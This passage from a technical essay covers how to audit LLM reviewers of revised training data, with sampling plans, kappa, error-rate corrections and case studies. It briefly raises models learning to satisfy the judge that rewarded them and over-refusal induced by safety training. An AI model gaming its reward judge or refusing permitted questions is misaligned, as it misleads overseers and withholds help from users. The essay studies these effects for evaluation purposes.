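The prompt also includes an instruction not to reject a version merely because the original lacks the new fact, which is sensible because the purpose is to add such a fact. But the prompt requires an overall decision as well as the eleven marks, and has no rule that one fail must lead to a rejection.

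Of 20,055 usable cases, 12,564 produced a pair that passed these checks. Eight master's students in criminal law then read the pairs. Two students judged each pair independently, and a law professor settled their disagreements. They discarded 1,086 pairs. If those decisions were right, 8.6% of the pairs that passed the eleven-point review still had errors.

Wang and colleagues list several reasons for discarding a pair but don't count how often each occurred. The reviewer had already answered a question about each reason.

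| Why people discarded a pair | What the model had already checked |
|---|---|
| Another act in the case still established the charge | Whether the new facts cover every such act |
| The altered version contradicted important facts in the original | Whether it respects explicit details and avoids contradictions |
| The change worked only with the help of a second defence | Whether it keeps to one defence |
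| The change required rewriting much of the case | Whether it preserves the other important facts |

Suppose a man steals from a shop on three days, and the altered version of the case adds a psychiatric report on his condition during the second theft. Even if the report excuses that theft, the other two still establish the charge. The prompt tells the model to look for this problem, but the model still passed some pairs that had it, so directing a reviewer's attention to a fault doesn't ensure that the reviewer will recognise it.

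### What the legal figures leave open

The share of bad pairs that the model reviewer caught is unknown, because people read only the pairs it had accepted. The pipeline dropped 7,491 of the usable cases before the human review. If it was right to drop all of them, it stopped 87% of the cases that it couldn't alter properly. If it was right to drop only 1,000, it stopped 48% of them and discarded 6,491 good cases. Some cases probably failed at the planning stage, before the model reviewed a draft, so neither percentage would measure the model reviewer alone.

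The human verdicts are uncertain too. The two students disagreed on 1,492 pairs, or 11.9%. Wang and colleagues don't report a kappa, but from their counts it could be at most a little above 0.5, if both students rejected every pair that was finally discarded. It would be close to zero if nearly all the discards came from the professor's rulings. A single student would have rejected between 5.9% and 14.6% of the pairs on average, so a spot check with one reader could have given a misleading error rate.

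The paper also describes the human review in two ways. The main text mentions a "stratified inspection" by criminal-law annotators, which suggests that they read a sample. The appendix describes a full reading, with counts for four batches that add up to the size of the finished dataset. A full reading therefore seems more likely, but someone who read only the main text would judge the data's reliability differently.

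The students may also have been unable to check an earlier step, in which the model removed evidence lists, procedural history and hints of the verdict from the original facts before anyone altered them. If the students compared the altered version with this cleaned text, they couldn't have noticed anything important that the cleaning had removed. The same problem would arise with any revised answer that is rewritten twice if people see only the second rewrite.

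### Smaller checks of whether two texts match

The students made 25,128 readings in total, which would take about 840 hours at two minutes each. In most projects, people read far less. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-5-mini's decisions on whether two claims from a peer review mean the same thing. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) checked another model's decisions on whether a predicted edit request is for the same change as the user's real one. In *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), students judged whether paraphrased questions kept their meaning. In *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026), two people judged whether rewritten Wikipedia sentences had become neutral, which tests whether a revision achieved its purpose, not whether it is consistent.

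The table compares these checks with Faghih and colleagues' check of paraphrased test questions. An earlier section gave their results for school mathematics.

| Study | Sample | Readers and blinding | Agreement with the model | Kappa with the model | Who was stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | 150 pairs of claims | One, who didn't see the model's verdict | 89.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
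| Kikuta | 100 pairs of edit requests | One, who didn't see the model's verdict | 93% | 0.86 | Neither, by much |
| Faghih and colleagues | About 1,250 paraphrased questions | Five in all; blinding not described | 92.4% to 98.0%, depending on the dataset | Not reported | People |
| Yu and colleagues | 500 paraphrases of 100 questions | At least three per pair, who saw only the two questions | Not reported | Not reported | People, slightly |
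| Sun and colleagues | 120 rewrites of 40 sentences | Two, who didn't know which system wrote which rewrite | Not reported | Not reported | The model |

The agreement figures look similar but come from different kinds of sample. Faghih and colleagues' readers appear to have seen only paraphrases that the automatic checks had accepted, so they could disagree with the checks only by rejecting a paraphrase. Kappa would have been useless here, because it is always zero when one of the two raters has accepted everything.

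Kikuta chose 50 pairs that the model called matches and 50 that it didn't, so the annotator could find both kinds of mistake. The annotator found that four of the matches and three of the non-matches were wrong. The even split makes the kappa of 0.86 easier to interpret, but that kappa doesn't carry over to data in which matches are rare.

The same paper also checked a model's decisions about which user messages were valid edit requests. The annotator, who couldn't see those decisions, agreed with 93 of 100 acceptances but judged 28 of 50 rejected messages valid. Kappa over the whole sample was 0.41. Reading only the accepted messages would not have shown how often the model rejected valid ones. Kikuta accepts losing valid messages to keep the dataset clean.

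Two reviewers with similar pass rates can also disagree about which paraphrases to reject. In Yu and colleagues' study, students accepted 83% of the paraphrases, counting one per question, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of a larger set. At those rates, they could disagree on nearly 30 of every 100 paraphrases if they rejected entirely different ones. DeepSeek-V3 had also supplied the reward for training the paraphrasing model, which may have learned to produce paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 in particular would accept. Two judges from other developers accepted slightly fewer, 83.7% and 85.8%.

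In Sun and colleagues' study, people were more lenient than the model. The two raters, whose kappa with each other was 0.68, passed between 65% and 92% of the rewrites, depending on which system wrote them. The model passed between 47.5% and 70% of the same rewrites. It had instructions to be strict and to count partial fixes as failures, which may explain much of the gap. The 40 rewritten sentences were not a random sample, so the gap may be larger or smaller for the other 67 sentences in the test set.

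### Refusals that contained answers

Reading one class of verdicts can still be very useful, as a check on safety data shows. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. A small judge model, Gemma-3-4B, labelled a response as a refusal if it declined to pick a point on the survey's scale. Three people then read 500 responses labelled as refusals.

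The three people found by majority vote that 136 of the 500 (27.2%) contained a real answer. In a typical case, a model said it had no specific data and then estimated a 3. The three agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.976). They couldn't see the judge's reasoning, but they must have known its verdict, because their task was to mark where they disagreed with it.

The reading showed how common the mistake was and what caused it. It also validated a simple rule-based screen, which the group then ran on all 218,901 responses labelled as refusals. Correcting the labels reduced the models' measured extra refusals on sensitive questions from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points on average. Much of the change came from one small Arabic model, whose figure fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 because the judge had often mistaken its long, hedged answers for refusals.

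The reading couldn't show how many refusals the judge had labelled as answers. Suppose a developer used this judge to remove refusals from 10,000 training responses, and it removed 2,000. At the measured rate, 544 of those would be answers removed by mistake. The other 8,000 might include no refusals or several hundred, and the developer would have to read some of them to find out. For a developer worried about teaching a model to refuse too often, the refusals left in the data matter more than the answers lost.

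The sample may be unrepresentative even for the class that people read. The screen flagged 27.6% of the 500 sampled responses as probably mislabelled, but 36.5% of the full set. A random sample of that size should usually fall within about four points of the full figure. The sample probably included too few responses from the models with the most errors, so the true rate of mislabelled refusals may be higher than 27.2%.

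### Where people fall short

People agree well only when the question is clear. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged whether 4,452 paraphrases followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Depending on which model wrote the paraphrases, kappa between annotators was 0.76 or 0.92 when the only permitted change was to a preposition, and 0.23 or 0.16 when the change was to a synonym. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, and a consistency criterion can leave naturalness out.

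The reliability of human checks also depends on the reviewer's expertise. None of those annotators had formal expertise in African American English, and their kappa on paraphrases into that dialect was 0.45 or 0.59. A reader without medical training could miss that a revised answer has confused two drugs with similar names. A model might do better there, so the person isn't necessarily right when the two disagree.

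People who look for errors in the same text often mark different ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the longer texts, but their marks overlapped little, with an F1 score of 0.20 on the stricter of two measures. GPT-4o marked 258 errors and the smaller Gemma3 marked 85, and both models' marks overlapped even less with the people's. But on the shorter texts, GPT-4o's marks matched one person's about as well as the other person's did. Without an agreed list of the real errors, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from differences of opinion.

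Planted errors would settle that, because the tester knows where they are, but few studies appear to have given people and models the same planted errors to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts for models to find, but compared models with people only on the overall scores they gave the manuscripts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted contradictions. It also had people rate how naturally 50 of these read, but didn't ask them to search for any. The ratings for flow were relatively low, so the contradictions may have been easier to spot than real errors, yet the AI reviewers still did poorly. People would plausibly catch more, but these studies don't test that.

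Human reviewers may also make more mistakes as they tire. Each law student read 3,141 pairs, and the published counts don't separate early verdicts from late ones. A developer can test for this by spreading revisions with known faults throughout the reading. Using the planted omissions from the model reviewer's own test would also provide the missing comparison of how often people and the model catch the same errors.

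Unlike people, a model reviewer doesn't tire, and it can read every pair, but it tends to repeat its mistakes. If it treats hedges as padding, it will do so throughout the dataset. Repeated errors do more harm to the training data, but they are easier for people to find because a modest sample will probably contain several examples. Rare faults that differ from one answer to the next are much harder to find by sampling.

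### Dividing the work

A spot check removes only the errors that people read. If the law students had read a random 500 of the 12,564 pairs, they would have found about 43 of the 1,086 bad ones and left over 1,000 in the dataset. But they would probably have noticed the recurring reasons that pairs were bad. The developer could then have rewritten the prompt, or added a separate question about repeated offences, and rerun the review on the whole dataset. For most revised training data, checking a sample and rerunning the review is a better use of people's time than reading everything. A full reading makes more sense for a small dataset, or for one that will serve as a standard for others.

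*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that human review has not kept pace with the amount of text models now produce, so developers have to choose what people read. The main ways of choosing give developers different information.

| What people read | What it measures or catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of accepted revisions | The residual error rate | Good revisions that the gate rejected |
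| A random sample of rejected revisions | The share of rejections that were mistaken | Bad revisions that the gate accepted |
| High-stakes revisions | The errors that could do most harm | Errors in ordinary answers, which the model also learns from |
| Revisions on which reviewers or votes disagree | Borderline cases and gaps in the criterion | Errors that every reviewer accepted |

A developer needs random samples of both the accepted and the rejected revisions to estimate the catch rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 revisions, the gate accepted 962, of which 12 were bad, and rejected 38, of which 18 were bad. People who read only the accepted revisions would see few errors, but they couldn't tell whether the reviewer had caught most of the bad revisions or there had been few to catch. Reading all 38 rejections would take little extra time and show how many bad revisions the reviewer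 had caught.

Cases where the model reviewer's votes split deserve extra reading, but they can't replace the random sample. Kikuta's judge voted three times on each pair of edit requests. The annotator agreed with 91 of its 96 unanimous decisions but only 2 of its 4 split ones. Four cases are too few to establish that split decisions are right half the time. Someone who read only those four would also have missed five of the seven disagreements.

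The person who settles a disagreement should also be free to choose a label that neither side gave. In another part of *Peerify*, two models labelled how well 800 claims from peer reviews were supported, and they disagreed on 320. The human arbitrator sided with GPT-5-mini on 158 of these and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 136, and gave a different label to the remaining 26. A third label isn't possible when the only choices are "consistent" and "inconsistent", but it is if the reviewer also names the fault or grades its importance.

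A simple program can sometimes save people a lot of reading. Zahraei and colleagues' screen classified 345 of the 500 responses as clear refusals, and the annotators didn't dispute any of them. The annotators could have found all 136 mislabelled responses by reading only the other 155. But a developer first needs people to read a full random sample, as this group did, to find out whether the program's "clear" cases are clear.

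The developer should leave any extra reading out of the error rate estimate, unless they correct for how the items were chosen. If people read 200 random revisions and 200 medical ones, and find most of the errors in the medical ones, averaging over all 400 would exaggerate the error rate of the whole dataset. When there are several revisers or subjects, it helps to check some items from each. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues checked 50 pairs for each of three programs that extracted the claims, and the annotator's agreement with the judge ranged from 84% to 94%. The difference could be chance with samples that small, but a single average would have hidden it.

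The readers should see the same two texts and the same criterion as the model reviewer, but not its verdict. Accepted and rejected revisions should be mixed in random order so that readers can't guess the verdict from the batch. A second person should read at least some of the same items, and the developer should record both readers' verdicts before they discuss them, as Wang and colleagues did with their students.

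People can also look for patterns that recur across revisions. Nakajima and Mizuno had two people, one of whom had no part in designing the study, read 80 rewritten abstracts from 40 papers, ten from each of four fields. The readers saw each original beside rewrites by two models, labelled A and B in an order that varied from paper to paper, and noted any patterns in vocabulary, structure or tone. A developer could have people read 40 revised answers this way before they give any verdicts, then count how often the patterns they notice appear across the whole dataset.

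## Calculating how many bad revisions remain

A developer can calculate the residual error rate from three numbers. Let b be the share of revisions that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. Of all revisions, the gate wrongly accepts a share b(1 − c) and rightly accepts a share (1 − b)(1 − f), so

residual error rate = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose 10% of 10,000 revisions are bad, and the reviewer catches 60% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. It accepts 400 of the 1,000 bad revisions and 8,730 of the 9,000 good ones, so 4.4% of the 9,130 accepted revisions are bad. If it caught only 25% of the bad revisions, 750 of the 9,480 accepted revisions (7.9%) would be bad.

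If the gate sends rejected revisions back for another attempt, b, c and f should describe the whole loop.

### How much the starting share matters

The table gives the residual error rate for several starting shares, with a false-rejection rate of 3% throughout.

| Bad revisions before the gate | Catch rate 25% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
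| 10% | 7.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 24.9% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| 57% | 50.6% | 35.3% | 12.0% |

If 10% of revisions are bad and the reviewer catches 60% of those, a developer could improve the reviser until only 3% of its revisions are bad, or improve the reviewer until it catches 90%. The two changes help about equally, with 1.3% bad revisions remaining after the first and 1.1% after the second.

The last row uses a figure measured in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, where Yu and Xiong (2026) had a one-billion-parameter model turn 1,000 web documents into other formats, such as questions with answers. Before any special training, 57.0% of the results had answers that were wrong or that the source didn't support, and another 8.2% had off-topic questions. After training that rewarded faithfulness, 96.1% were faithful. Reformatting a web page is harder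 than rewording an answer, so the 57% doesn't predict the error rate for alignment data. But it shows that an untested reviser can be this bad, and at that rate, a checker that catches 90% of bad revisions still leaves about one accepted item in eight bad.

A reviewer can have high overall accuracy but catch so few bad revisions that removing the ones it flags barely lowers their share. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested a panel of language models on pairs of sentences from a grammar benchmark, 5.5% of which were faulty. The panel's verdicts were 94.9% accurate, but accepting every pair would have been 94.5% accurate. The panel caught about 11% of the faulty pairs, so removing everything it flagged would have lowered their share only from 5.5% to about 5.0%.

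### Working back from the rejection rate

Developers rarely know the starting share, but they can always count rejections. The reviewer rejects a share bc + (1 − b)f of all revisions, and rearranging this gives

b = (rejection rate − f) / (c − f).

In the example, the reviewer rejects 600 bad revisions and 270 good ones, or 8.7% of the total. The formula gives (0.087 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.10, which is the correct share of bad revisions. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

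Without the correction, the rejection rate can understate or overstate the share of bad revisions. This reviewer rejects 8.7% of revisions when 10% are bad, and 4.7% when only 3% are bad.

The correction also helps interpret Yu and Xiong's figures. Their judge, a small model trained on a larger model's labels, was 95% accurate in validation. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of faithful results and misses 5% of unfaithful ones. Correcting for these errors raises the untrained model's share of unfaithful results slightly, from 65.2% to 66.9%. But the judge flagged only 3.9% of the trained model's results, fewer than the 5% it would flag if all of them were faithful, so the formula gives a negative share. The assumed error rates must be wrong for those results. The same judge had supplied the reward during training, so the trained model may have learned to produce results that the judge accepts.

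A low rejection rate doesn't show that few errors remain. In *Dual Optimal* (2026), filters removed 8.8% of a set of model-generated training examples, and a student's audit put the error rate in the rest at no more than 10.8%. If 10.8% was the true rate and every removal was correct, 18.7% of the original examples were bad and the filters caught 47% of the bad ones.

### Three estimates from the same 500 labels

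The catch rate and false-rejection rate are themselves estimates, and their errors carry over into the corrected share. If r is the rejection rate among N revisions, and people have labelled m₁ bad and m₀ good ones, then

variance of b ≈ [r(1 − r)/N + b²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)².

Running the reviewer on more revisions shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts used to calculate c and f, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. In their simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

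Suppose people label a random 500 of the 10,000 revisions and find 50 bad ones. The developer could estimate the starting share in three ways:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Count the bad revisions among the 500 | 10% | ±2.6 points |
| Correct the rejection rate using c and f | 10% | ±3.6 points |
| Estimate the bad share among accepted and rejected revisions separately, then weight by the gate's totals | 10% | ±2.1 points |

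The correction does worse here than ignoring the reviewer. The last method does best. It takes the share of revisions that are actually bad among those the reviewer accepted (4.4%) and rejected (69%), and weights each by the size of its group: 0.913 × 4.4% + 0.087 × 69%. Its margin of error is the same as simple counting would give with about 770 labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, given a large random sample, the last method is the most precise of those they compared. They also tested it on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with 40 to 50 human labels in each test. Its 90% intervals, and those of two equivalent methods, were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are nearly useless. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that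 using related methods to combine a judge's verdicts with human labels gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than the labels alone, even though the judge was off by about 13 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can save human labels if the reviewer is good enough. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answerer. Measuring the judge's error rates took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 pairs, and in none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it marked GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct check. By the paper's formula, the reviewer in the example would need about 40% more labels than a direct check, or about half as many if its catch rate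 were 90%.

### Weak reviewers and borrowed error rates

The correction divides by c − f, so it becomes unstable when the reviewer rejects bad revisions only slightly more often than good ones. If c is 10% and f is 3%, a one-point error in the rejection rate changes the estimated share by 14 points.

When few revisions are bad, the result also depends heavily on the false-rejection rate, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Suppose 3% of revisions are bad, and c and f are still 60% and 3%. If the developer estimates f at 4%, the estimated share of bad revisions falls to 1.3%, and if they estimate it at 2%, the share rises to 4.7%. A one-point error in the catch rate changes the share by only about 0.05 points. Shen and colleagues limit c and f to ranges that are plausible given the labels. This reduced the mean squared error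 by up to about 9% but introduced a small bias.

Reusing old error rates saves money on labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new data have a different share of bad items, provided that c and f stay the same. The method that treats accepted and rejected revisions separately doesn't work in that situation, because the share of errors among accepted revisions changes with the share of bad items in the data.

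But c and f often change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one set of error rates to correct a judge's marks for two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (c − f was 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). On mathematics, the models were almost equal and the judge's error rates looked similar for both, but the correction put Gemma clearly behind.

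The same could happen with two revisers, A and B. Suppose 10% of each one's revisions are bad, but the reviewer catches 60% of A's errors and only 30% of B's, perhaps because B's are subtler. The reviewer rejects 5.7% of B's revisions. Correcting that figure with the reviewer's error rates on A's revisions gives an estimate that 4.7% of B's revisions are bad, which wrongly makes B look about twice as good as A.

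Catch rates measured on planted errors carry a similar risk. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, using the 80% rate in the main example gives a corrected share of 7.4% instead of 10%. Planted errors are still useful for comparing prompts, but the developer should estimate the starting share from the reviser's own output.

### What a clean sample proves

A developer who only wants to know what fraction of accepted revisions are bad can have people read a random sample of them and count the bad ones. The reviewing model's verdicts can't make this estimate more precise, because the model accepted every revision in the sample.

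A check of 100 accepted revisions can find no errors even if some accepted revisions are bad. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until e reaches about 3%. For larger samples, this upper limit on e is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If 1% of accepted revisions are bad, people must read 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. At the same rate, a set of 40 labelled pairs, like the one OAT-Rephrase used to tune its reviewer, would have only a 33% chance of including a bad revision.

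To estimate the catch rate from samples of accepted and rejected revisions, the developer must weight the two samples by how many revisions the gate accepted and rejected. *RARE* (2026) gives an unweighted estimate for a model that filtered text for a benchmark. Researchers checked 120 of the model's rejections and 120 of its acceptances. They agreed with 69 of the rejections and found that 8 of the accepted items should have failed. The paper reports that the filter caught 69 of 77 bad items, or 89.6%.

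That figure is right only if the filter rejects about half of the items it checks. If it rejected 10%, the bad items it caught would make up 5.75% of the data and the bad items it missed would make up 6%, for a catch rate of 49%. The paper also reports only 4.2% false negatives across this filter and another, but that is a percentage of all the items checked, and 8.3% of the accepted items were bad.

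### Rare errors that matter most

If nine of the 9,130 accepted revisions have lost a warning that could prevent serious harm, a random sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including at least one of them. If all nine are among 900 medical answers, a random sample of 300 of those answers has a 97% chance of including at least one.

Choosing where to look requires some idea of where serious errors occur. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often a model fails by making its failures more common, labelling a sample of them and adjusting the result back to the original rate. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the models and tasks tested. But the method's estimates could be far too low or too high when the amplified sample missed many of the ways the original model failed. Similarly, a developer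 who reads only medical answers would learn nothing about dangerous errors in electrical advice.

### A plan for 2,000 human labels

Suppose the developer can collect 2,000 labels, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each, and will tolerate a residual error rate of up to 3%. They should set the 3% limit before anyone reads the data.

| Labels | What people read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
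| 200 | Revisions that no later sample includes | Tune the criterion and the reviewer's prompt |
| 400 | Random accepted revisions | Estimate the residual error rate |
| 100 | Random rejected revisions | Estimate the catch rate and false-rejection rate |
| 300 | Random accepted revisions from high-stakes subjects | Look for rare, serious errors |
| 100 | Second readings of revisions from the three samples above | Measure how often people disagree |
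| 900 | The same four samples again, with new revisions | Retest the gate after a repair |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends keeping the tuning data separate and collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition. If there are several revisers, the sample should therefore include at least 30 revisions from each.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings where the model's verdict is less reliable. In the example, a rejection is right only 69% of the time, so the plan gives rejections 100 of the 500 labels instead of the roughly 44 they would get in a proportional split. Dividing the labels evenly between accepted and rejected revisions would waste labels. When Choi and colleagues spread 200 labels evenly over groups of very different sizes, the typical error was 4.6 points, compared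 with 2.5 for a proportional split.

After tuning, the developer fixes the prompt, runs the gate on all 10,000 revisions and draws the samples. Suppose people find 18 bad revisions among the 400 accepted ones and confirm 69 of the 100 rejections. The residual error rate is then 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.9% to 7.0%. Across the full dataset, this implies that the gate accepted about 411 bad revisions and rejected about 600. The starting share of bad revisions is therefore about 10%, and the catch rate is about 59%, with an interval of roughly 48% to 71%. These estimates should exclude the high-stakes sample.

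The developer presumes that the gate lets through too many bad revisions unless the samples show otherwise. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to testing whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The developer accepts the gate if people find no more than 6 bad revisions among the 400 and no serious ones among the 300. If the true residual rate were 3%, the chance of finding so few among the 400 would be less than 5%. The rule is demanding, because a gate with a true rate of 1% would pass that part of the test about 89% of the time, but one with a rate of 1.7% would pass only about half the time. Even if people found no serious errors in the high-stakes sample, the serious error rate in those subjects could be as high as 1%.

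With 18 bad revisions, the gate in the example fails. To decide whether to repair it, the developer can calculate the catch rate needed to meet a limit t:

required catch rate = 1 − (1 − f) × [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − b) / b].

To keep remaining bad revisions within a 3% limit, the reviewer has to catch 73% of the bad ones. Repairing the review is reasonable if the missed errors have a recognisable cause, such as dropped conditions, that a targeted question or a stronger reviewer might catch. If 57% of revisions were bad, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the bad ones, and the developer should replace the reviser first.

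A repaired gate needs new samples and should get only one retest, since two attempts raise the chance of accepting a gate at the 3% limit to nearly 10%. Checking the results after every few labels requires a method designed for that. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes one that relies on random human audits rather than the judges' accuracy. In simulations, the method stayed valid even when all the judges were wrong about the same items, roughly 8% of the total.

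The developer should abandon the gate if it fails the retest, or if the first round shows that it rejects bad revisions barely more often than good ones. They can then train on the original answers that are sound, or start again with a different reviser and a new set of labels.
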